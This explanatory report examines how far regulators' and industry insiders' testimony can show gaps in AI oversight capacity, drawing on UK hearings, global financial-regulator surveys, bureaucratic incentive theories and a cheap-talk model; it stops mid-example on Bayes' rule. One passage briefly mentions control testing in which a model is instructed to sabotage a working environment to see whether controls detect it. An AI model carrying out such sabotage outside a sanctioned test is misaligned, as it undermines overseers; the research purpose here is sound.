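# How reliably regulators and industry insiders can judge gaps in AI oversight capacity

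## Why insiders are asked, and what their answers are meant to show

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through regulators, public bodies that apply the law to organisations that build or use AI systems. Outsiders can rarely observe how well this works, so legislators, researchers and journalists ask the people involved. *Insider testimony* means statements about oversight by people with a role in it (regulators, company staff, vendors, former employees), made in surveys, interviews, hearings or public remarks. Many claims about governments' ability to oversee AI rest on this testimony.

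On 4 February 2026, for example, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked three regulators how difficult it is to regulate AI and whether they needed more resources, expertise or powers. Their answers appear in the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), a transcript that the witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), called the lack of resources "a significant problem". The EHRC's budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said the pace of change was the biggest difficulty but called it "a challenge that we are resourced to meet", with around 60 AI and machine learning experts in-house. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said that his office could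 always use more but "we work within the envelope we have".

Only one of the three complained of a serious shortage, but Computer Weekly's headline, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, presented Stephenson's complaint as the message of the whole hearing. The article reported Breeze stressing that regulation could not keep pace with AI but left out his remark that Ofcom had the resources to cope. In September, after holding ten oral sessions and receiving over 70 written submissions, the committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

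When regulators say they cannot oversee AI, their statement is evidence of a real inability only if it concerns the right quantity and they are in a position to judge that quantity correctly.

### Capacity, performance and the gap

"Oversight" covers several quantities that can move in different directions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people inside AI companies can still oversee research and development (R&D) as AI systems do more of it. It does not cover government regulation. The paper defines oversight of a process as the extent to which someone understands it and exercises informed control over it. It distinguishes how much oversight the process needs, how much people achieve, and their capacity to achieve it, which includes expertise and resources such as labour and monitoring tools. The gap is the difference between the oversight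 needed and the oversight achieved.

The same split works for a regulator, with small changes. *Oversight capacity* is the staff, skills, money, legal powers and information access that a regulator could use to oversee AI. Legal powers matter more here than in the original setting because a company can inspect its own research without a statute. *Oversight performance* is what the regulator achieves with that capacity, such as the share of violations it finds and corrects. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved.

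Oversight capacity does not guarantee performance. Chan and colleagues note that cost or negligence can lead an organisation to forgo oversight it could have carried out. Enforcement can also be slow. According to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of rules on misinformation, formal legal powers do not by themselves indicate enforcement capacity. The European Union had the power to act against the platform X under its Digital Services Act, but took almost two years from opening proceedings to reach its first decision that X had broken the law.

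Suppose a regulator audits the AI systems that employers use to select job applicants, and each inspector could complete ten audits a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 20 | 30 |
| Audits the inspectors could complete (capacity) | 200 | 300 |
| Audits they complete (performance) | 160 | 240 |
| Systems that need an audit (need) | 400 | 800 |
| Systems that go without one (gap) | 240 | 560 |

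In Year 2, the regulator has hired ten people and completes 50% more audits than the year before. Its gap has still more than doubled, because employers adopted AI faster than the regulator hired. The head of the agency could truthfully tell a committee that capacity had grown, that performance had improved, and that the agency was falling further behind. A committee that heard only one of these statements would be misled.

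The example also rests on an unstated judgement that every system needs an audit every year. Someone who thinks one audit every two years is enough would put the need in Year 2 at 400 and the gap at 160, which is smaller than the gap in Year 1. Because people weigh the benefits of oversight against its costs differently, Chan and colleagues track changes in the need for oversight and leave its absolute level open. Two witnesses can therefore agree on every fact about an agency and still report gaps of different sizes.

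Discussion tends to settle on capacity partly because it is the easiest of these quantities to count. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025 against a goal of 140. That shortfall of 15 posts is a poor measure of the oversight gap. Only two of the office's six units deal with the rules on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The goal of 140 is itself an estimate of need, and others have proposed 200 posts just for the team that implements the Act.

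At the February hearing, all three answers to the question about resources and powers were about capacity: a budget, a number of experts, and, in the ICO's case, new powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. Breeze later said Ofcom regulates around 150,000 services under the Online Safety Act, which gives some idea of the need. None of the three estimated what share of violations their agency finds.

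### Error, bias, reliability and validity

Suppose that the question is the right one, and that many witnesses answer it with a number. Each answer can then be thought of as a sum:

answer = truth + bias + random error

*Random error* differs unpredictably from one witness to the next. An inspector who happens to have seen three bad cases this month guesses high, and one who has had a quiet month guesses low. These errors tend to cancel out in an average, so its typical random error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent answers. If random error typically puts a single guess off by 20 percentage points, it typically puts the average of 100 independent guesses off by 2.

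*Systematic bias* is error in a consistent direction. Surveying more people does not reduce it, because their answers are wrong in the same direction. A larger survey only makes the wrong estimate look more precise. If every witness guesses about 25 points too high, the average will be about 25 points too high whether 100 or 10,000 people answer.

In statistics, a measure has *reliability* if repeating it, or having a different person use it, gives much the same result. This differs from ordinary speech, where a "reliable" witness is one people can believe. A measure has *validity* if it measures what it is said to measure.

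A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, 20 inspectors might estimate what share of employers use AI to screen job applicants by consulting the same register, to which employers report voluntarily. If the true figure is 40% but most employers never report, the inspectors might all answer between 9% and 11%. They would agree almost perfectly, but each would be wrong by about 30 points, and 200 more inspectors using the same register would make the same error.

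At the February hearing, Stephenson described a real case of the same kind. The British tax authority, HMRC, used AI to look for people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, she said, the people had not permanently left. Some might have come home across the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken the flight. Missing data of this kind bias the check towards concluding that someone has left. Catching the mistake required finding out where the people were, because repeating the check on the same data would not have revealed it.

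Validity can also fail without any bias in the answers. If every agency head reported staff numbers accurately, their answers would be a valid measure of staffing but still a poor measure of the oversight gap, as the two years in the table show.

### Who the witnesses are, and why anyone asks them

People who give insider testimony stand in different places, and each is close to a different part of the system.

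Agency heads know their budgets, priorities and dealings with ministers. Stephenson is one. Another is Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK. PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026) reported that Rathi warned in a June speech that regulation cannot keep pace with AI. Front-line staff, such as inspectors and investigators, know individual cases: what a company handed over, how long the analysis took, and which complaints nobody had time to open.

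Company executives know what their firm spends on compliance and what regulators have asked of it. Vendors, who sell AI products to other businesses, hear what buyers worry about. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators coordinate their work, interviewed vendors for *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*. One interviewee contrasted high-level principles with the concrete signals that businesses wanted, such as a pointer to a recognised international management standard. That is useful knowledge about how rules reach the market, but the interviewee could not see how a regulator investigates.

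Employees of the companies that develop the most advanced models, often called AI labs, can see models before release and know whether colleagues follow internal safety procedures. Former employees have the same kind of knowledge up to the day they left. Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff on how much oversight people exercise when AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions.

The main reason to ask these people is that much of the relevant information is not public, and some of it has never been written down. Chan and colleagues point out that there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review, and they expect some of the measurements they propose to be too commercially sensitive to share beyond auditors or key government officials. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have reported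 metrics on how their staff use AI in research and how productive they are, but none on how well staff understand the work. Understanding is half of oversight by the definition above, and outsiders who want to know about it have little choice but to ask.

Regulators often lack the information as well. Kitco's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) quotes a warning from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, that financial authorities "cannot successfully harness or oversee AI" without hard data on its adoption and risks.

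Asking insiders also takes less effort than testing controls directly, since a questionnaire takes only an afternoon. To measure whether a company's controls would catch a misbehaving AI system, researchers have to build a copy of the company's working environment, instruct a model to sabotage it, and count how many attempts the controls detect. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff for one of their measures, which compares human and AI performance on research tasks. They say a version based on researchers' own reports would be easier to run but less objective.

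### The argument from testimony

People who cite insider testimony seldom spell out how it supports their conclusion. Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. *Relevance*: witnesses answer the question that matters.
2. *Sincerity*: they say what they believe.
3. *Untainted belief*: interested parties did not form their beliefs for them.
4. *Access*: they can see the thing that the question is about.
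5. *Independent error*: their errors are independent of one another.

The conclusion is that, if many witnesses report an oversight gap, a gap of roughly the reported size probably exists.

An insider's answer must be relevant to the conclusion drawn from it. Someone who wants to know the size of the oversight gap may ask an agency head whether the agency needs more resources. But this answer does not show how large the gap is. In the invented example, the truthful answer is "yes" in both years, although the gap is more than twice as large in one year as in the other.

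Sincerity means that witnesses say what they believe. This premise fails when an executive who privately thinks the rules are too weak tells a committee that they are adequate, or when an official knowingly overstates a shortage. Untainted belief concerns how witnesses came to hold their views. A regulator may honestly repeat an opinion that began with the industry it regulates, which is one way regulatory capture (the industry's steering of regulation towards its own interests) can work. Questions that detect lying would not detect this.

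Access is about what the witness could have known. A frank inspector with no obligations to industry may never have seen the records that would show how often a system fails. The inspector will usually answer anyway, and on a questionnaire that answer looks the same as one from a colleague who has seen the records.

These four premises apply even to a single witness. Independent error comes in when somebody counts witnesses and treats their agreement as extra support. Statisticians measure how far errors go together with a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the errors of *n* witnesses all have the same correlation ρ with one another, and are equally large on average, then the average of their answers is only as precise as the average of

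*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

witnesses whose errors are unrelated. With 100 witnesses and a correlation of 0.25, which could arise if they read the same briefings and attend the same conferences, the formula gives 3.9. A survey of 1,000 such witnesses would still be worth slightly fewer than four independent ones.

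## What regulators and companies say about gaps in AI oversight

An insider's answer supports a claim about oversight capacity only if the question was about that capacity. Researchers who survey regulators and companies also ask how much AI an organisation uses, which risks worry its managers and which rules they want. Journalists and analysts have presented some answers to these other questions as evidence about oversight.

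Two recent surveys cover financial regulators around the world. In finance, a regulator that checks on individual firms is usually called a "supervisor". Both surveys include some answers about capacity to oversee AI, but their most widely repeated figures concern other things.

### The Cambridge survey

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) that financial authorities cannot oversee AI without hard data. The report is based on a survey of 628 organisations: 130 central banks and other financial regulators, 352 financial firms and 146 AI vendors. Of the firms, 149 were traditional institutions such as banks and insurers, and 203 were fintechs, newer companies that build financial services around software. The Centre wrote a separate questionnaire for each of the three groups, using the same wording where possible. It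 collected answers online between October 2025 and January 2026, in ten languages, and reached participants through partner organisations, direct approaches and LinkedIn. Participation was voluntary and confidential, and respondents were senior managers, technology leads and officials who knew their organisation's AI strategy.

The Centre warns that the answers reflect "the perceptions and self-assessments of respondents rather than independently verified metrics". It adds that institutions already engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. Of the 130 regulators, 79 come from emerging and developing economies and only two operate in North America. The survey therefore contains almost no testimony about financial oversight in the United States, home to the companies whose AI models most of the firms use.

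Its most quoted result is that 40% of firms and 20% of regulators put themselves at an advanced stage of AI adoption. Respondents placed their own organisation on a five-step scale (very limited, exploring, piloting, scaling and transforming), and the Centre counts the top two steps as advanced. The share was 47% among fintechs and 30% among traditional institutions, so regulators trail the banks and insurers by about 10 percentage points rather than 20.

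The survey also asked respondents to pick their top five from a list of 13 systemic risks. Only 32% of vendors picked cyber and operational resilience (whether systems keep working through attacks and failures), against 46% of firms and 59% of regulators. The Centre suggests that roles and incentives may explain such differences. The question format explains a small part, because many respondents picked fewer than five risks. The published percentages add up to about 4.4 choices per regulator and 3.8 per vendor. If vendors had picked as many risks as regulators, in the same proportions as their actual choices, about 37% would have picked cyber resilience, which is still far below 59%.

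The gap between vendors and regulators is probably real, but it concerns how much oversight they think AI needs. It is only a rough guide even to that, because a ranking doesn't show how serious respondents consider each risk. For example, a vendor who considers all 13 risks grave must still leave eight out of the ranking.

Some of the firms' answers contradict each other. The Centre asked firms which rules apply to their use of AI. Of the 333 that answered, 216 selected the option that both AI-specific and financial rules apply, and 193 selected the option that they face no regulatory requirements on AI. These add up to 409, so at least 76 firms must have selected both. Either many firms understood the options differently from the researchers, or the published chart contains an error. Either way, a reader can't tell how many firms are subject to AI rules.

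The survey's seventh chapter, on regulation, addresses oversight capacity more directly. The Centre reports that 24% of authorities collect data on AI adoption in the industry, 34% plan to within two years, and 43% have no such plan. Fewer collect data on specific problems. Half of the regulators named algorithmic bias as a top risk, but only 5% collect data on it. Dependence on outside suppliers was named by 43%, while 18% collect data on firms' reliance on outside AI providers.

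These figures are more trustworthy than the adoption ratings because an official can know whether the agency collects a certain kind of data. Information is part of oversight capacity as defined here, but the question doesn't cover whether the authority has the legal power to demand the data or whether the data it collects are any good. An authority that learns about banks' AI models through inspections rather than regular data collection might answer "no".

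Asked what regulators should do next, 79% of regulators prioritized investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments, compared with 44% of firms and 47% of vendors. Firms and vendors most often asked for clearer guidance (69% and 67%). The companies' answers do not show that they have confidence in their supervisors. An agency that copes well may still want better tools, so the regulators' answers do not measure a shortage.

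Regulators answered one direct question about what constrains them in monitoring AI in financial services. Their answers appear among the difficulties of adopting AI rather than in the chapter on regulation, which may be why they received less attention.

| Constraint on monitoring AI | Advanced economies (51 regulators) | Emerging and developing economies (79 regulators) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited internal expertise or resources | 57% | 75% |
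| Insufficient AI technical expertise | 41% | 62% |
| Insufficient tools, infrastructure or data standards | 35% | 48% |
| No standard measures of fairness, explainability or risk | 39% | 43% |
| Insufficient funding | 20% | 38% |
| No clear mandate or legal authority | 22% | 29% |
| Firms reluctant or slow to respond | 8% | 8% |
| No major constraints | 20% | 15% |

Across both groups, 88 of the 130 regulators (68%) reported limited expertise or resources, and 22 (17%) reported no major constraint. Most financial regulators who answered feel they lack something they need to monitor AI, and they blame their own skills and tools far more often than uncooperative firms.

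The survey does not show how large the regulators' shortages are. A regulator that would like one more specialist and a regulator that has none would tick the same box. The most popular option also combines a lack of expertise with a lack of resources, which call for different remedies. The regulators were not asked how much monitoring they think they ought to do, so their answers can't be used to estimate the oversight gap. Questions about the number of staff or completed examinations would have been more informative.

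### The State of SupTech survey

The other survey is about suptech (supervisory technology), the software and data tools that financial authorities use in their own work. The Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions published the *State of SupTech Report 2025* in December 2025. According to Lehtmets (2025), in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*, the report draws on four years of data from 312 authorities, and 148 of them, in 105 countries, took part in the 2025 survey. Andres Lehtmets advises supervisory authorities on such technology and was on the research team for the Cambridge survey.

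Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for the credit-rating and data company S&P Global, cite findings that 56% of 148 supervisors reported limited internal capacity to supervise technology-driven innovations, and 54% reported insufficient capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models. One of the four co-authors works for Digital Transformation Solutions, which owns a platform that catalogues supervisory technology tools.

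The 56% figure covers technology-driven innovations in finance, which include crypto-assets and new ways to pay as well as AI. A supervisor could therefore give this answer because it struggles with digital currencies.

The 54% figure is narrower but ambiguous, because a supervisor may lack the skill to examine banks' models or the skill to judge AI tools it might buy for itself. Fernández and colleagues take the figure to be about banks' models and treat it as a sign that supervision could become less effective. But Lehtmets lists the report's subjects as suptech adoption, data governance, AI and cloud usage, governance and operating models, and constraints on implementation, all of which concern the authorities' own technology. If the question appeared among the constraints on implementation, some supervisors probably had their own tools in mind.

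In the Cambridge survey, 70 of 130 regulators (54%) reported insufficient AI technical expertise for monitoring, the same percentage as in the suptech survey. Many of the same authorities may have answered both surveys, so the match is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. In the Cambridge survey, 17% of regulators said they had no major constraints. If all the rest have some trouble monitoring AI, the share with a problem is 83%.

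Supervisors' answers differ more on a simpler question, their own use of generative AI. Fernández and colleagues report that 34% of supervisors were at least piloting it, with 16% running pilot programmes, 16% in limited deployment and 2% in sustained deployment. In the Cambridge survey, which ran within about a year of the other, 52% of regulators said they were at least piloting it. Differences in wording and in who chose to reply could produce this gap of 18 percentage points, and so could real growth between the surveys. Anyone who quotes a single figure for how many regulators use AI should allow for an error of about that size.

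The World Economic Forum (2025) cited a more positive finding from the same suptech report, that the number of authorities with at least one suptech tool rose from 54 in 2022 to 197 across 140 countries. Because 197 is more than the 148 authorities surveyed in 2025, the count must include data from other years or sources, and part of the rise may reflect a larger pool of authorities. The growth in suptech does not conflict with the reported lack of capacity, because an authority can own a digital reporting system and still be unable to examine a bank's AI model.

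### Using AI and overseeing AI

A regulator uses AI when its own staff or systems rely on it, for example to search trading data for signs of market abuse. It oversees AI when it examines how the companies it regulates use AI and makes them fix problems.

An agency can use AI widely without being able to oversee how banks use it, and the reverse is also possible. If every employee drafted letters with a chatbot but nobody could follow a bank's documentation of its credit-scoring model, the agency could still fairly describe itself on a questionnaire as scaling AI. An agency that banned chatbots for security reasons but employed five statisticians to examine banks' models in detail would score near the bottom for adoption.

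The World Bank writes in the Cambridge report that by mid-2025, staff at financial authorities in emerging and developing economies were widely using generative AI for drafting and summarising, but many of these authorities still had limited capacity to monitor AI in the financial sector.

The uses of AI that regulators reported are consistent with this. The Centre asked about 28 possible uses. The ones that most regulators had deployed or were piloting were detecting market misconduct (31%), supervising controls against money laundering (27%) and protecting consumers (25%). All three help regulators oversee finance, and the list of 28 does not include examining a firm's AI models.

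AI can greatly help regulators oversee things other than AI. Fernández and colleagues describe a tool that Italy's markets regulator, CONSOB, developed with the University of Trento to find misleading environmental claims in green bond documents. It cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes, so CONSOB can now check more bonds. The tool does not help CONSOB judge whether a bank's lending model discriminates.

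The capacity to use AI in regulation overlaps somewhat with the capacity to oversee it. People who understand machine learning can build a regulator's tools and also question a bank's engineers, and regulators reported a shortage of such people when the Centre asked about adopting AI and again when it asked about monitoring it. Some tools also serve AI oversight directly. In Project Noor, the Bank for International Settlements (owned by central banks) is working with the British and Hong Kong regulators on a prototype that would let supervisors test whether banks' models are transparent, fair and robust.

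A regulator's adoption of AI may be weak evidence of its capacity to oversee AI. In the Cambridge figures, 17 of the 51 regulators in advanced economies placed themselves at the advanced stages of adoption, but only 10 of the 51 reported no major constraint on monitoring AI. So at least 7 of the 17 advanced adopters, and possibly all of them, did not report being free of major constraints.

Nevertheless, several accounts of these surveys, including the Cambridge report itself, draw conclusions about oversight from adoption figures without further argument. The report notes that 28% of regulators and 52% of firms are at least piloting AI agents, calls this a regulatory blind spot, and warns that the industry is outpacing regulators' adoption of agent-based oversight tools. But the 28% covers agents used for any purpose, and according to Fernández and colleagues, supervisors mostly use them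 for low-risk internal jobs such as summarising meetings and helping with code.

Fernández and colleagues make a similar jump when they write that "oversight of the financial sector's AI use is nascent" and support it with the 2% of authorities that have deployed generative AI in their own work. Their classification of AI use puts oversight of banks' AI at the most advanced level, which seems to imply that an authority must automate its own work before it can inspect anyone else's models.

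Their reason for expecting a link is that as banks move to automated decisions in real time, supervisors who work by hand will see less of what happens and find it harder to assess the models involved. This is plausible for high-speed activities such as trading, where a person cannot read every transaction, but less so for a bank's yearly review of its credit model, which a skilled person can examine by hand. Testing the argument would require comparing how many faults supervisors who use AI heavily find in the firms they supervise with how many are found by those who use it lightly.

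The Reuters story about the survey, carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, simplified the reasoning further. It opened by casting doubt on regulators' ability to monitor and combat the risks of powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos, citing their slower adoption of AI and their lack of data on emerging harms. The lack of data is relevant, but the story left out the most direct evidence in the report, which was the regulators' own answers about what constrains their monitoring. It also quoted a World Bank official, Harish Natarajan, on authorities that lack data and skills, but he was talking about what they need to embed AI in their own work.

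No regulator in the survey could have rated its ability to deal with Mythos, because the Centre stopped collecting answers in January 2026 and Anthropic released the model in April.

The trade press did better in one case. National Technology's *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds* reported that most regulators face constraints in monitoring AI, mainly limited expertise and resources, although its headline mentioned only adoption.

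### Interviews in Britain and Nigeria

Four years earlier, the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 report by Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, had distinguished "Regulation of AI" from "AI for Regulation". The researchers interviewed staff at UK regulators of different sizes and found significant gaps in readiness for both. They grouped the gaps into those of the regulatory system as a whole, single organisations and individual participants. Interviewees described obstacles including limited knowledge and skills, poor coordination between regulators and a lack of resources. They also thought that the two kinds of work supported each other, and wanted a shared vocabulary and shared training.

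These interviews are relevant because the researchers asked about readiness to regulate AI and kept those answers separate from answers about using it. But they are dated. They took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and some regulators may have built up expertise since then, as Ofcom's in-house team of AI experts suggests.

The Office for AI, the government unit then responsible for AI policy, commissioned the study. A working group of regulators gave input and feedback throughout, so regulators were advisers to the study as well as its subject. The report's main recommendation was a hub that would pool AI expertise for all regulators and would need to be based at a "politically independent institution, established as a centre of excellence in AI". That is close to a description of the Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The institute therefore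 stood to gain from a finding that regulators lacked expertise and should share it. This does not show that the interviewees exaggerated, but it is a reason to want evidence on the same point from a source that would not be a candidate to host the hub.

A small study from Nigeria has the opposite weakness. In *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026) asked the relevant question, how ready institutions are to regulate AI, but they asked lawyers instead of regulators. Early in 2024 they posted an online questionnaire with mostly open-ended questions to a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers, and 27 completed it. In December 2024 they held a focus group with seven more, recruited at a professional conference. These lawyers worked in fields such as finance, insurance and corporate law.

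The participants had limited confidence in institutional capacity and worried about the lack of enforceable rules on AI. Lawyers are well placed to judge whether rules are missing, since they can read the statutes, but few of them would know how many technical staff a Nigerian regulator employs or how it chooses its cases. However, Okoro and colleagues also mention that a major commercial bank was fined hundreds of thousands of dollars under Nigeria's data protection law in 2024. The fine shows some capacity to enforce a related law, though it does not prove that a regulator could oversee AI.

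The 27 who replied were about 7% of the group, and people who feel strongly about a subject are more likely to fill in a form about it. Okoro and colleagues wanted depth of insight and did not claim a representative sample. Their study is useful for understanding why a Nigerian lawyer might doubt the regulators, but it cannot show how common the doubt is or whether it is justified.

### What agency heads say about their own resources

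Unlike survey responses, public statements by agency heads do not answer set questions, so readers have to infer from the wording alone which part of oversight the statements concern. Readers could easily mistake the June speech by Nikhil Rathi of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for an admission that the FCA cannot cope, but PYMNTS reported it as a warning about the pace of regulation.

Rathi said that "legislation will never keep up" to explain why the FCA is changing its methods by writing fewer detailed rules in some areas, working more alongside firms, and sometimes acting before the law catches up. He also said that the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. For comparison, he cited "buy now, pay later" lenders, which took about six years to come within the FCA's remit.

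Those remarks concern the FCA's legal powers, which are part of its capacity, and not a shortage of staff or skills. Hiring more staff would not make Parliament legislate faster, and while a type of lender remains outside the FCA's remit, the agency has little power over how that lender uses AI.

At the February hearing, by contrast, Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC complained about a lack of funding. More money could help with her problem but would do little for Rathi's. A tally of regulators who "say they cannot keep up with AI" would include both without showing this difference.

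## How self-interest shapes what regulators and companies report

When Mary-Ann Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the EHRC was short of money, she was speaking to people who could press the government to provide it. The EHRC's budget had not increased since 2012, which supports her complaint. But an agency with enough money might have complained too, so listeners have to judge how much of the complaint reflects the facts and how much reflects the speaker's interests.

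The argument from testimony depends on witnesses being sincere, but even a sincere witness can mislead by choosing which facts to report. In Year 2, the invented agency that audits hiring systems did more audits, but the gap still widened. A head who wants more inspectors will emphasize the wider gap, while one who fears dismissal will emphasize the extra audits.

### What regulators stand to gain

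Scholars of bureaucracy disagree about what officials want, and their theories predict errors in opposite directions.

The economist William Niskanen argued from 1968 onwards that officials try to enlarge their agency's budget because their pay and prestige grow with it. They often succeed because the legislators who fund the agency, unlike the agency itself, do not know what its work costs. The theory predicts that AI regulators will exaggerate both the need for oversight and their own lack of resources.

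Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist, replied that senior officials gain little from a bigger budget if most of it pays for routine work that brings them risk and trouble. He argued that they prefer small, elite agencies that do interesting work close to political power, and try to pass the rest to other bodies. If so, officials would misreport the kind of shortage they face more than its size. For example, a senior official might ask for ten machine learning specialists to study advanced models when the agency needs a hundred inspectors to clear a backlog of checks on ordinary hiring software.

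Two other theories explain why regulators might claim to be competent. Daniel Carpenter, who studied the US Food and Drug Administration, argued that an agency's power rests on its reputation among companies, courts and legislators. A regulator that admits it cannot follow how banks use AI lets them know that it probably won't catch violations. Christopher Hood argued that officials care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, since the public notices failures more than successes. Until something goes wrong, the safest thing for officials to say is that matters are under control. After a failure, they can blame a lack of resources, so a careful official puts the shortage on record beforehand. Blame avoidance can therefore lead officials to overstate or understate their capacity, depending on the timing.

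The Cambridge survey of financial regulators does not fit well with Niskanen's theory that bureaucrats try to maximize their budgets, since fewer respondents blamed a lack of funding than a lack of technical expertise. However, the most common answer did mention "resources", and a confidential survey response could not win a regulator a bigger budget.

All four theories are probably true of some officials some of the time. Speakers stand to gain different things depending on who is listening and what the listener can do.

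| Setting | What is at stake for the regulator | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Funding bid to a finance ministry | Next year's budget | Overstates the shortage |
| Hearing on whether the agency does its job | Reputation, perhaps the head's post | Understates the shortage |
| Inquiry after a failure | Blame | Overstates the shortage at the time |
| Debate about creating a new AI regulator | Powers that it could lose | Understates gaps in its own field |
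| Meeting with the companies it regulates | Their willingness to comply | Understates the shortage |
| Confidential survey | Very little | Smaller error, in either direction |

The February hearing combined these settings, because the committee wanted to know both how the regulators were coping and what else they needed. The EHRC depends on a government grant, so it had more to gain by complaining to Parliament than Ofcom did, which charges fees to the companies it regulates. William Malcolm's answer that the ICO could always use more but works within its "envelope" would have suited a regulator trying to show that it was coping or one asking for more.

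The debate about a new regulator also gives existing agencies a reason to sound confident. In 2024 techUK, Britain's technology trade association, noted that the ICO's plan for AI described existing data protection law as suitable for dealing with the technology's risks. The ICO may well have been right, but saying the opposite would have strengthened the case for a new law that another body might enforce.

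### How much an interested adviser can convey

Listeners can allow for a speaker's interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much information still gets through when they do. In the model, a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on it. In the case of AI oversight, the sender is a regulator and the receiver is a committee that decides how much extra support to give it.

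The regulator knows its true shortfall, a number between 0 (it has all it needs) and 1 (it has nothing). The committee does not know the number and considers every value equally likely. After hearing the regulator's message, it chooses a level of support, also between 0 and 1. The committee wants the support to equal the shortfall, while the regulator wants 0.1 more. This difference is the regulator's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the support given and the support it wanted, so a miss of 0.2 produces four times the loss of a miss of 0.1. Sending a message does not itself add to either side's loss, the committee cannot check whether the message is true, and both sides know about the bias.

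A regulator cannot credibly report exact figures under these conditions. If the committee believed whatever number it heard, a regulator with a shortfall of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the support it wanted. The committee would foresee this and subtract 0.1, so the regulator would report 0.7, and so on.

Vague messages can still be credible even when regulators have a stake in the answer. Suppose that regulators say "small" when the shortfall is below 0.3 and "large" when it is above. The committee then gives 0.15 on hearing "small" and 0.65 on hearing "large", which are the midpoints of the ranges 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1.

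- A regulator with a shortfall of 0.2 would like 0.3. Saying "small" gets it 0.15 too little, and saying "large" gets it 0.35 too much. It tells the truth because the only available exaggeration is too big.
- A regulator with a shortfall of 0.5 would like 0.6, which is much closer to 0.65 than to 0.15, so it says "large".
- A regulator with a shortfall of exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both levels of support. It doesn't care which message it sends, and this is why the dividing line falls there.

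If the line between small and large shortfalls were at 0.5, the committee would give 0.25 to a regulator claiming a small shortfall and 0.75 to one claiming a large shortfall. A regulator with a shortfall of 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would claim a large shortfall. Others just below the line would do the same. The line therefore has to move down until a regulator exactly on it is indifferent between the two claims. With a bias of *b*, that happens at 0.5 − 2*b*, which is 0.3 here.

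A third message is impossible with a bias of 0.1. In the solution for this case in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Even if the lowest range had almost no width, three ranges would need 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than the whole scale.

Repeating the calculation for other biases shows how quickly reports lose detail. The last column gives how far off the committee's support typically is, measured as the square root of its average squared error.

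| Regulator's bias | Most messages possible | Dividing lines | Committee's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | None needed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.29 |

If the bias is 0.25 or more, the committee learns nothing by asking. A smaller bias does not mislead the committee on average. In the example, the committee gives 0.15 in 30% of cases and 0.65 in the other 70%, which averages 0.5, the same as the average shortfall. But the committee loses detail, because an answer of "large" covers everything from a moderate problem to a complete lack of capacity.

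The regulator also loses from this. Its average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could commit to reporting the exact shortfall and the committee believed it. An agency with a modest bias should therefore welcome an outside audit of its staffing, even though the audit would stop it exaggerating.

Dean also points out that the words have no fixed meaning, and that the sender could use the names of football teams instead. If every agency with more than a minor shortage calls it "desperate", a committee should read "desperate" as "more than minor".

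Real witnesses probably reveal more than the model predicts. In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, less information got through when the two sides' interests diverged, as the model predicts, but senders' messages were consistently more informative than the theory allows. Officials also risk their careers if they mislead a parliament, and listeners can check some of what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. The number of AI specialists on an agency's payroll is information of this latter kind. If an agency asking for money leaves the number out, listeners can reasonably guess that it would not help the agency's case.

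The model is too optimistic in another respect, because its committee knows the size and direction of the bias. A real committee may know neither. Suppose an agency understates a shortage to protect its reputation. If the committee assumes that the agency is exaggerating to get a larger budget and discounts the reported shortage, the correction makes the error worse.

### What a report of a shortage is worth

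Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a listener should learn from a witness with something to gain. Suppose 100 regulators are all bidding for money and 50 of them have a serious shortage, so the probability that any one of them has a shortage is 50% before it reports anything. Regulators with a shortage report one 80% of the time, and regulators without one report it 60% of the time.

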